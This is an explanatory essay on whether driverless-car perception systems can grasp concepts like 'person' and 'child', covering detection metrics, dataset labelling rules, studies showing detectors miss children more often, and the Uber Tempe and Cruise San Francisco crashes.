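# "Child" and "person" in machine perception: can AI systems acquire the concepts that safe driving needs?

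## How a driverless car sees, and what it is to have a concept

In a driverless car, an automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving. The driverless taxis now on public roads run at what engineers call Level 4, which means they need no human driver within set areas and conditions. Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 3,000 such cars in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

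An automated driving system has to sort the things around it into kinds, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Human drivers do this too, but they also know a lot about each kind. A driver who recognises a child at the kerb knows that the child may run out without looking, and eases off the accelerator. A machine could label the child correctly without anticipating this or slowing down. Whether current machines have this limitation, and how anyone could tell, is partly an engineering question and partly a question about what concepts are.

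### From the sensors to the steering

A Level 4 car might turn into a street with a primary school at 8:40 a.m., travelling at 25 mph. Parked cars line both sides. A boy of about seven stands at the kerb, looking across the road at two friends. In the classic design, the car processes the light reflected from his jacket in a sequence of separate stages to determine its next movement.

The newest Waymo cars carry four kinds of sensor (Waymo, 2026). Cameras record colour and fine texture, enough to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. Lidar sweeps the street with laser beams and builds a cloud of points, each with a distance, accurate to centimetres at close range. Radar measures distance, speed and size, and keeps working in rain and snow. Microphones pick up sirens and the direction they come from. A stored map supplies whatever stays the same from day to day, which frees computing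 power for what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. At this first stage, the car's data on the boy are a patch of coloured pixels, a clump of points 30 metres ahead and a radar echo with a speed near zero, not yet grouped as one object.

The detector finds objects in the sensor data and gives each a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as "pedestrian, 0.93". The people who design and label the training data determine how fine the classes are. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of camera methods for protecting people outside vehicles, reproduces a US Department of Transportation scheme that divides pedestrians into children, adults and elders. A detector whose only class is "pedestrian" gives all three the same label.

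Tracking then links detections over time, so that the system treats the boy in this frame and the boy in the last one as a single object that stood still for two seconds and then moved half a step forward. Prediction uses these tracks to estimate likely paths over the next few seconds, in which the boy might stay where he is or cross. The last stage, the planner, chooses the car's path and speed. According to Waymo, it takes in the map, the objects nearby and where they might go, and outputs a trajectory, a speed, a lane and steering manoeuvres.

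In a strict version of this design, the planner has no image of the boy, only the few numbers that the earlier stages kept. If those numbers amount to "pedestrian, stationary, 98 per cent likely to stay on the kerb", the planner has a clear lane and no reason to slow. Two stages earlier, the system discarded the information about the friends across the road, whose presence would worry any parent.

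A driverless car can still receive information or advice from a person elsewhere, which is called remote assistance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the exchange is mostly questions and answers. For example, when traffic cones are arranged oddly, the car sends a question about which lane they close. An agent looks at live camera feeds and a 3D reconstruction of the scene, rewinds if necessary, and replies or proposes a path. The automated driving system keeps control throughout and can reject the advice.

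About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The median delay each way was about 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from those abroad. At 25 mph a car covers 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds, so it travels more than three metres during the round trip, not counting the time the agent needs to read the question. Remote assistance therefore suits a car that has already stopped at something it can't interpret, but it is too slow to help when a boy steps off the kerb.

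Remote help also complicates any credit given to the machine, since the person who answers a query about cones supplies the knowledge of what cones mean. That person can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes an incident in which an agent answered "No" to a Waymo car's query about whether a bus was a school bus with active signals. How much driverless fleets rely on such help is not public. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven American companies how often their cars receive it, and all seven refused to say. Most said that their agents only advise, but Tesla's can take over and drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph.

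### One network or several

The chain of stages is the older way to build these systems. Waymo (2021) still described its software as perception, behaviour prediction and planning, with machine learning inside each part. The other extreme is a single neural network that turns raw sensor data into a path or steering commands. The British company Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task, and Tesla replaced its modular code with a similar approach. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded in a talk that separate modules had been easier to debug, but said that "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

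The dispute is relevant to the boy at the kerb because a system's design affects which details about him reach the planner. In early modular systems, a programmer decided what to record about each object. For a vehicle, this might be its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Anything the programmer left out, such as the direction of a child's gaze, never reached the planner. A network trained on the whole task can learn which information to keep. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables that would be enough for good driving.

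A single network is hard to check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects both a single network that runs straight from pixels to steering and a mass of small specialised modules. Waymo says that the modules become impossible to maintain, and that the single network gives engineers little insight into how it reaches a decision.

Waymo instead runs a hybrid system, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects along with embeddings, which are learned strings of numbers that summarise them. A second component is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about images. It is too slow for split-second control and is used for rare scenes whose meaning matters more than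 their geometry. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road with a clear lane past it. Judging by geometry alone, the car could drive on, but the vision-language model contributes a signal in favour of turning round or taking another route. (Vision-language-action models also output the driving path.) A third component, the world decoder, takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The cars run smaller "student" versions of these networks, trained to reproduce the behaviour of much larger "teacher" networks.

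During training, error signals pass back through all the components, so the system's parts learn together. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how many parts it has. The gap between the companies is probably narrower than their marketing suggests. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could not establish how it works.

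Under the old design, an outsider could learn which distinctions the car made by reading its list of classes. That list is a poor guide when the system uses embeddings. Understanding AI suggests, based on a 2024 Waymo research paper, that each object in the current system probably carries a learned vector, which for a pedestrian might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. Such a system could treat children differently from adults without having a "child" class, or it could have the class and not use it.

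### What a detector's scores measure

Engineers judge a detector by comparing its output with human labels for the same images. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians. The detector finds 90 of them, but it also marks 10 other things as pedestrians, including a postbox, a shadow and a figure on a poster.

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The miss rate is the remaining 10 per cent. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, here also 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Recall and precision are equal in this example only because there are as many false alarms as misses.

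Neither figure is fixed. The detector attaches a confidence score to every candidate, and the engineers choose a threshold below which the system discards the candidate. Say the results above came from a threshold of 0.5. With invented but typical-looking numbers, moving it might do this:

| Confidence threshold | Found, of 100 | False alarms | Recall | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
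| 0.3 | 96 | 40 | 96% | 4% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 75 | 2 | 75% | 25% | 97% |

With the threshold at 0.3, the car misses few people but often brakes for postboxes, which annoys passengers and risks a rear-end collision. At 0.8 the ride is smooth, but the car misses one pedestrian in four. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once. Reducing both requires a better detector or a second sensor that fails in different situations.

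Tracking makes these numbers less worrying, because a car has many chances to detect the same person. But the misses are not independent, since whatever hid the boy in one frame, such as a parked van or low sun, is usually still there in the next. If they were independent, a detector with a 10 per cent miss rate would miss someone in three successive frames only once in a thousand times.

An average can also hide which pedestrians a detector misses. If 90 of the 100 pedestrians are adults and ten are children, a detector that finds every adult and no child has 90 per cent recall, the same as one that misses 10 per cent of each group.

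### Three accounts of what a concept is

A pedestrian detector with no misses and no false alarms would have a recognition accuracy of 100 per cent, meaning that it would always give the label a human would give. Whether it would also have the concept of a pedestrian depends on what a concept is, and philosophers have not settled that.

The oldest account, the classical theory, treats a concept as a definition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, analysing a concept means giving conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for falling under it. For example, all unmarried men are bachelors, and nobody else is. The law often treats "child" this way, as a person below a certain age. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reports that philosophers have produced very few definitions that survive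 scrutiny. Psychologists also object that the theory doesn't explain why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and classify apples as fruit more quickly, when both meet the definition.

Prototype theory grew out of such findings, above all those of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s. According to the theory, something falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties associated with that concept, and no single property is essential. A trained detector works in a fairly similar way. It identifies pedestrians by a learned measure of their likeness to those in its training images, rather than by a definition, and it tends to do worse on unusual ones.

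The theory's weakness also carries over. Prototypes explain quick, unreflective judgements better than considered ones. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog, because they rely on what they believe about dogs rather than on how the animal looks. A driver who sees a small figure in a padded dinosaur costume outside a school makes the same correction without noticing, and takes the figure to be a child.

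A different line of thought starts from what a person can do with a classification after making it. Its main source is the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and its best-known living defender is Robert Brandom. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever a red thing is in view. The parrot may be as reliable as any human observer, but it does not know that a red thing is coloured or that it cannot be wholly green. The parrot can infer nothing from the noise it makes, so in Brandom's view it is not describing anything as red and does not have the concept.

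His second example uses a wand instead of a bird. Someone hands you a wand with a light that comes on when you point it at something "grivey". You find that cats and doorknobs are grivey, but dogs and window shades are not. You can now apply the word without error, but you still have no idea what you have found out. Similarly, if you find boxes in an attic with red, yellow and green stickers, you learn nothing from the stickers until you find out that the owner wants the red boxes thrown away, the green ones kept and the yellow ones sorted. Brandom takes this point from Sellars, who wrote in 1958 that words describe objects only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". Brandom's own phrase for it is "classification with consequences".

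Two of Brandom's further remarks apply to neural networks. He says that an ability to sort things does not become a concept just because it was learned and not innate, and that combining many small features into a complicated one yields only a compound label. Learning and complexity are what separate a modern detector from a simple photocell, but on Brandom's account neither is enough to give the detector a concept.

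A detector's response would count as applying a concept if it had a further effect. Brandom borrows from the British philosopher Michael Dummett the idea that a meaningful expression has both circumstances in which it is right to apply it and consequences of applying it. Precision and recall measure only whether the expression is applied in the right circumstances. The consequences may be further beliefs, or they may be practical. If a traffic light is red, it follows that the light is working and that the traffic it governs ought to stop.

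Sellars divided the use of language in a way that fits the driving pipeline well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* lists entries into language, as when someone reports what they see; moves within it, as from "it is raining" to "the street will be wet"; and exits from it, as when someone acts on a resolution. Detection resembles an entry, prediction a move within language, and planning an exit. This is only an analogy, but it shows a limit of the parrot comparison. A detector on a laboratory bench is like the parrot, but a detector in a car is not quite, because the label "pedestrian" may select one prediction model over another or widen the gap the planner leaves. The word has some consequences, set by engineers or learned from training data. For each concept a driver needs, it remains open which consequences the word has and whether they are the right ones.

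### A behavioural test

That suggests a test on the road of whether the system's driving changes in the way the fact warrants, including in unfamiliar cases. A system that passes applies the label correctly and also acts on what it implies. Here, "grasp" of a concept will mean only that.

The word "change" matters because a car that passes every school at walking pace is safe near the boy. But it would pass an empty pavement just as slowly, so its caution is no evidence that it distinguishes the two. The informative comparison changes one fact and keeps the rest of the scene the same. A tester could put an adult at the kerb in place of the boy, or have the boy's mother take his hand, and check whether the car's speed and position shift in a sensible direction. Changing his coat or the light should leave the driving much the same.

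Unfamiliar cases matter because rules or memorised examples can cover any finite list of familiar ones. Suppose the map marks a street as a school zone, with a lower speed limit from eight to nine in the morning. The car slows there at 8:40, apparently for the children. On Saturday the same children are at a fair in a park that the map shows only as a park. If the car slows there too, something about the children is affecting its driving; otherwise, it slowed on the weekday because of the map.

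The test is behavioural and has precedents in philosophy. One tradition, which includes Dummett, holds that concepts are abilities. On this view, someone has the concept of a cat if they can tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can sensibly say a chess computer thinks it should bring its queen out early, even though no line of its program contains that thought. We might likewise sensibly say that a driving network has the concept of a child, even if nobody can read its embeddings.

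Some philosophers require more than success on the behavioural test. Defenders of mental representations argue that an ability needs explaining, and that the explanation will be some inner structure for which behaviour is only indirect evidence. Brandom, from whom the test borrows, thinks concepts belong to beings who make claims, commit themselves by doing so and can be asked for their reasons, whereas a detector's output of "pedestrian, 0.93" commits nobody to anything. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, has a still stricter requirement, that a system be answerable to the world itself and not only to its own representations of it. A car could pass the behavioural test on every street in a city and satisfy none of these requirements. The boy's safety, though, depends on how the car moves, so a failure on the test is bad news whichever theory of concepts is true.

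Passing depends on common sense, which here means ordinary knowledge that isn't in the label itself but links it to its consequences. Drivers know that a child holding a parent's hand is less likely to bolt than one whose friends are calling from across the road, and that at twenty to nine more children are probably on their way. Hardly anyone learned this from a driving manual. A car needs some counterpart to this knowledge, whether engineers write it as rules, a network learns it from millions of miles of driving, or a vision-language model has already learned it from text.

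## Person: what the detector's category covers

A car can act on what the word "pedestrian" implies about an object only if its detector has first labelled the object a pedestrian. Which objects get that label depends on the people who prepared the training data, who had to decide how to treat wheelchairs, bicycles and shop dummies.

### How a detector learns the word

The process begins with annotators, who go through recorded camera images and lidar point clouds, draw a box around each object and pick its class from a fixed list. According to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the paper on Waymo's public dataset, experienced annotators made all the dataset's reference labels by hand. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, describe similar work on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. An outside company,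 Scale AI, labelled two frames per second, and the dataset's own team then checked every object's class and every box's position.

The network trains on these boxes. For each candidate region of an image, it outputs a score between 0 and 1 for every class on the list. A formula called the loss turns any mismatch with the annotator's choice into a penalty, commonly −ln(*p*), where *p* is the score for the correct class. If the annotator chose "pedestrian", the penalty is 2.3 for a pedestrian score of 0.1, 0.5 for a score of 0.6, and 0.05 for a score of 0.95. A second penalty measures how far the network's box is from the annotator's. The training software repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the total penalty across a very large number of boxes.

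For a region of a new image, the detector's confidence score is its score for "pedestrian". It reflects how closely the region resembles what the annotators boxed, so a score of 0.93 does not guarantee that 93 out of 100 regions with that score contain a person.

A region that nobody boxed counts as background, and the network learns to report nothing there. The detection loss also doesn't measure distinctions missing from the list of categories. If engineers merge "child" and "adult" into "pedestrian" before training, the loss doesn't penalize the network for confusing the two, though the network may still separate them internally.

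### Three label lists

The full nuScenes list has 23 classes, with separate ones for adults, children, police officers, construction workers, wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices. The scored benchmark has only ten. The dataset's paper, *nuScenes* (2020), describes merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, police officers and construction workers all became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices became "void" and are not scored.

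According to Waymo's *Perception* page, its public dataset has boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs, with no subclasses of person. The ranking described in Waymo's *3D Detection* averages over the first three categories.

Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities, has 30 classes. Argoverse's *Sensor Dataset* page defines a pedestrian as a person who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle, and who may be "walking, standing, sitting, prone, etc." Wheelchairs and strollers have their own classes, as does the "official signaler", a person with authority to stop and direct traffic. The dataset has no class for children. The benchmark in Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* leaves out the four rarest classes, including the official signaler.

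| | nuScenes: labelled as | nuScenes: scored as | Waymo: labelled and scored as | Argoverse 2: labelled as | Argoverse 2: scored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot | adult | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Child on foot | child | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Police officer directing traffic | police officer | pedestrian | pedestrian | official signaler | not scored |
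| Wheelchair | wheelchair | not scored | no class of its own | wheelchair | wheelchair |
| Stroller | stroller | not scored | no class of its own | stroller | stroller |

There is a good statistical reason for merging and dropping classes. nuScenes has 208,240 boxes for adults but only 2,066 for children and 503 for wheelchairs, and a score based on so few examples would be noisy. But a detector could then miss every wheelchair in the nuScenes test set without losing any points, and miss every child while losing very few.

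These are research datasets. Companies train their cars on private data, with category lists that outsiders can't see. But the public lists determine what most published detectors learn and what their scores mean.

Since 2020 nuScenes has also reported a measure that better reflects the consequences of a label. Fong and colleagues explain that it compares the plan a planner would make from the detector's output with the plan it would make from the human labels. A score of zero means the detector's errors made no difference to the plan. Missing a pedestrian far off to one side might barely raise the score, while missing one in the car's lane would raise it a lot. But the score depends on the planner, so if the planner treats children and adults alike, confusing them does not raise it either.

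### Detectors that accept any word

Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors, such as Grounding DINO, released in 2023, have no fixed list of categories. They take a typed phrase along with the image. One part of the network turns the phrase into a list of numbers, and another does the same for regions of the image. Training on large collections of captioned pictures makes the numbers for matching phrases and regions similar, so the detector can return the regions whose numbers are closest to those of the phrase. A user can ask for "person lying in the road" or "child in a dinosaur costume" even if no one has drawn a box around an example and labeled it with that phrase.

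This frees the detector from the annotators' list, which helps with rare things. Somebody still has to choose which phrases the car will look for, and different wordings of the same request can give different results. The larger difficulty is the same as with Brandom's wand, because the planner can't use "person lying in the road" until something connects that phrase to stopping. The comparison is a little unfair, though, since training on captions also places "toddler" near "child" and "pushchair". A later stage could use these relations, which a fixed list of class numbers doesn't contain.

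### Bicycles, wheelchairs and shop dummies

The rules that annotators follow in awkward cases show where a dataset's category ends. *CorrMem* (2026), a paper on making image labels follow written guidelines, reproduces Waymo's labelling rules. Annotators label as a pedestrian anything at least partly visible that they can recognise as one. People on kick scooters, Segways and skateboards count as pedestrians, but people riding bicycles count as cyclists. People inside vehicles are not labelled, but people standing on the bed of a truck are.

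Waymo's labelling rules count a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and leave the bicycle out of the box. *MicroVision* (2026), which introduces a dataset of cyclists, e-scooter riders and people on foot, labels the two separately, as a pedestrian and a vehicle. A sample specification in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) also classes people pushing such vehicles as pedestrians. All three therefore agree that the person is a pedestrian, but they differ on where the object ends, which can affect a planner that leaves a gap around each box. Waymo's annotators also leave out anything longer than two metres that a pedestrian is carrying, so the box for someone with a three-metre ladder covers only the person, and the car needs another way to represent the ladder.

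There is less agreement about wheelchairs. The *DARS* specification makes "wheelchair" an extra tag on the class "rider", explaining that speed prediction needs an exception for it. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people using mobility aids, has separate categories for a person alone in a wheelchair, a person pushing an empty one, and a pair in which one person pushes the other. It also distinguishes people walking with a walker from people resting on one. These differences affect how someone is likely to move, but a single "pedestrian" class does not record them.

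Argoverse's definition of a pedestrian includes "prone", so it covers someone lying in the road. The *DARS* specification covers "any live person on foot" and gives walking, running and standing as examples, so an annotator could reasonably be unsure whether it includes a man who has collapsed. A driver would immediately recognise him as a person and regard him as more urgent than anyone on the pavement.

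Waymo's annotators do not label mannequins, statues, posters or reflections. Marking a figure on a billboard as a person therefore counts as a false alarm, and over many examples a detector learns to avoid such errors. Lidar makes posters fairly easy to rule out because they are flat. Mannequins are harder because they have a person's three-dimensional shape. The main clues are their setting, such as a shop window, and their stillness, although a person waiting for a bus may also stay still for some time.

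Benchmarks measure recognition accuracy as agreement with human labels, so they can't reveal mistakes that the humans also made. Under Waymo's rules, annotators leave an object unlabelled if they can't tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian, so the hardest cases are the most likely to be left out of the test. If a padded costume keeps an annotator from recognising a child, for example, that child counts as background. The detector's score doesn't fall if it misses the child, and may fall if it detects the child correctly.

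### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Detectors find some people much more reliably than others, even among those whom every annotator would label. Researchers have mostly compared groups by age, sex and skin colour, and have found, for instance, that detectors miss children more often than adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) instead compares people by how they stand and which parts of their bodies the camera can see.

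They used EuroCity Persons Dense Pose, a set of street images from 31 European cities. Annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as knees, wrists and eyes, and noted which were hidden. The team took 34,720 images containing 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. They then used software to work out from the marked points whether each person's legs were together or apart, whether an elbow was sharply bent, and whether the person was facing the camera, facing away or side-on.

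The researchers then ran eight detectors on the images. Five were specialised pedestrian detectors. The other three were versions of YOLOv12, a fast general-purpose detector, and the team had trained one of them further on pedestrians. A detection counted if the area its box shared with the annotator's box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together.

With the confidence threshold at 0.25, the average miss rate was 22 per cent, but it ranged from under 6 per cent for the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, to 42 per cent for the worst, MGAN. The average gaps between groups were as follows:

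| Group that detectors missed more | Compared with | Difference in miss rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or knee bent | 6.8 |
| Elbows straight | An elbow sharply bent | 4.9 |
| Side-on | Facing the camera | 3.0 |
| Side-on | Facing away | 6.3 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
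| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden | Same joint visible | 4.7 |

The boy at the kerb has several of the features that these comparisons link to worse detection. He is standing still, probably with his legs together, and he is side-on to the car because he is looking across the road. If he steps back between two parked cars, they hide his legs. People who are crossing also tend to be side-on, so the detectors do worse on a group that is more important to detect than most.

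Scarcity in the data does not fully explain these gaps. Straight elbows are three times as common as bent ones in these images, yet detectors miss people with straight elbows more often. The gaps also remained when the team looked only at people more than 110 pixels tall, who are generally closer to the camera. Further training on pedestrians narrowed most of the gaps for YOLOv12, but its gap between side-on and back-facing people grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

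The figures for individual joints compare different people, and someone with a hidden ankle usually has a hidden knee too, so the effects of separate joints overlap. The height cut-off also excludes most people lying in the road, whose boxes are wide and low. The detectors work on single camera images, without lidar or tracking, so the results show where such detectors are weak but don't give the miss rate of a driverless taxi.

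### From images to encounters

A detector that misses 22 per cent of people in single images may still be good enough for a car, because tracking uses many frames. The extra frames help less if the misses are correlated, so that a person missed in one frame is likely to be missed in the next.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 30 per cent of images, and the car gets ten frames in one second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten frames would be 0.3¹⁰, or about one encounter in 170,000.

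Now suppose that the same 30 per cent comes from two kinds of encounter. In three-quarters of them, the person is in plain view and the detector misses 10 per cent of frames. In the other quarter, a van hides the person's legs and the detector misses 90 per cent. The average miss rate per image is still 30 per cent, since 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. But in the second kind of encounter, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Overall, the detector misses the person in all ten frames in almost 9 per cent of encounters.

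Both detectors would get the same score on a benchmark of single images. Real cars fall somewhere between the two, because lidar and radar can detect some of the people a camera keeps missing.

The detection challenge on Waymo's public dataset does not take time into account, and its scoring leaves out any labelled person whom no lidar beam reached. The nuScenes tracking benchmark does measure time. It records how long a tracker takes to pick up each object and the longest gap during which it loses the object. Fong and colleagues consider the second figure highly relevant, because losing someone for several seconds is worse than losing them briefly many times. According to *nuScenes*, the best entry in the 2019 challenge took 0.96 seconds on average to pick up an object, and its longest gap per object averaged 1.38 seconds. A car at 25 mph travels about 15 metres in 1.38 seconds. Such delays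 bear on whether a car can stop in time, though these averages include cars and buses as well as people, and the technology has improved since 2019.

### Tempe, 2018: a person with a changing label

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed her. A safety operator was at the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

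Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and doing about 44 mph. The system classed her as a vehicle, then as "other" when lidar detected her less than half a second later. It then switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times. It changed the class to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds before the impact, "other" at 1.5 seconds and "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds, without ever classing her as a pedestrian.

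The changes were so harmful because the system's prediction of an object's path depended on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Herzberg's past positions could have corrected these predictions, since they showed steady movement across the road. But whenever her class changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded under the old one, so it treated her as a series of new objects with little or no position history.

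In nuScenes, human annotators give each object one class for as long as it is in the scene, because a car does not turn into a bicycle as one approaches it. Uber's software could link detections over time, but when it changed an object's class, it did not treat it as the same object.

The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Even if the system had recognised Herzberg as a person, it might not have predicted that she would continue across the road, although she was already visibly crossing it.

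By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had determined that it could not steer around her. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid hard stops for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. The operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

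The system detected that something was there with time to spare. Classification failed, which caused persistence to fail too, so the system did not keep track of her as a single lasting object. Inference failed separately, because the designers had not accounted for a common way that people behave.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. In a simulation of the same scene, the revised system began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact. Newer designs that carry a learned summary of each object from moment to moment don't have to tie that object's history to a class name. But outsiders can't easily check how any company's system behaves when it keeps changing an object's class.

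### San Francisco, 2023: a person the system lost

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped with her pinned underneath, then drove towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived. Zipper (2026) writes in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that a human driver would probably have stayed put.

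Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, published in January 2024, traces the second movement to two errors. The software that interprets collisions mistook this one for a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic, which is sensible when the collision is with another vehicle and nobody is on the ground.

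In the other error, the system briefly detected the woman's legs but did not classify them as belonging to a person or track them. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a camera on the left side of the car from the impact until the car finally stopped. So when the car started to pull over, the system's model of the scene did not include a person under the car. The car reached almost 8 mph and stopped because the system detected a fault in how its wheels were turning.

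This was partly a failure of detection, though it fits the pattern that Khoshkdahan and colleagues found only loosely, because here the legs were the part that remained visible. Few training images are likely to show legs sticking out from under the car that carries the camera. The failure of persistence was more basic. The system had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead until just before the collision. People do not vanish, so she had to be close by, and the absence of a detection was no evidence that the road was clear. A driver who had felt the bump would have inferred where she was without seeing any part of her. The car had registered a pedestrian in front and then an impact, but its software did not combine the two to infer where she was.

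California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the collision software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. The change would probably have prevented the car from dragging the woman, but a car can follow this rule without representing that anyone is underneath it. Cruise had little time to develop the software further. As Zipper recounts, the company paid her a settlement of roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

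## Child: harder to detect, and different to act on

The people Uber's and Cruise's cars hit were adults. An automated driving system can fail in more ways with a child. It may miss the child, detect a person without recognizing that the person is a child, or recognize the child but drive as it would past an adult. Researchers have fairly good measurements of how often detectors miss children, much weaker ones of how often systems classify them correctly, and almost none of how recognizing a child affects the driving.

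### How often detectors miss children

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, took the published results of 33 detection methods on a standard set of photographs, marked each person as a child or an adult, and compared the miss rates. Children had a higher miss rate than adults with 27 of the 33 methods, including the best 24. On average, their miss rate was 1.3 times that of adults, a gap of about 4 percentage points. (The paper gives this as "0.04 percentage points", but its other figures make sense only if 0.04 is a fraction.) The sample of children was small, about 41 of the 589 people (7 per cent), and the photographs did not show driving situations.

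Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran a much larger comparison, with eight neural-network detectors and 8,311 street images from four collections. Their annotators labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 23.75 per cent of the adults and 43.89 per cent of the children. The difference, reported as "20.14% higher", is in percentage points; the children's rate was 85 per cent higher than the adults'. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection.

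| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

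The two most accurate detectors had the largest relative gap between the age groups, missing a child about five times as often as an adult. They also missed the fewest children, so one of them would still be the best choice from this list for detecting children. At night the average miss rates rose to 38 per cent for adults and 63 per cent for children, though the collection taken entirely at night contained only 68 children.

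These detectors are now several generations old, and two tests of a newer one, YOLOv12, don't show whether the gap has closed. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included it in their 2025 comparison of postures, but their images have no age labels. For *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), Aly and ElAarag trained it to pick out children, elderly people and disabled people at crossings. The detector missed about 26 per cent of them, but the paper gives no separate figure for children.

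### Braking tests with child dummies

Tests of whole cars are more up to date. Most cover automatic emergency braking, a feature of ordinary cars that brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. It is much simpler than an automated driving system, but it is the technology that testers regularly try on child-sized dummies.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four popular car models in 2019. According to the Australian motoring site WhichCar, the cars struck a child dummy running into the road in 89 per cent of runs, and an adult dummy in 60 per cent at 20 mph in daylight. The child dummy came out from between parked cars, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its size from that of its late appearance. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA tested newer versions of the same four models. At night they avoided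 the dummy in 60 per cent of runs, up from none in 2019, but this time AAA used only an adult dummy.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tests cars with a child dummy. IIHS's *Front crash prevention* explains that the dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight while the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph. IIHS's *2026 Toyota Venza* records that the car avoided the child dummy at both speeds, and Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* reports that every model in one batch earned a good or acceptable rating for pedestrian braking overall. These results are a clear improvement on 2019, even allowing for the different test conditions. But IIHS runs its adult tests in the dark, so its results can't show whether a given car performs worse with children than with adults.

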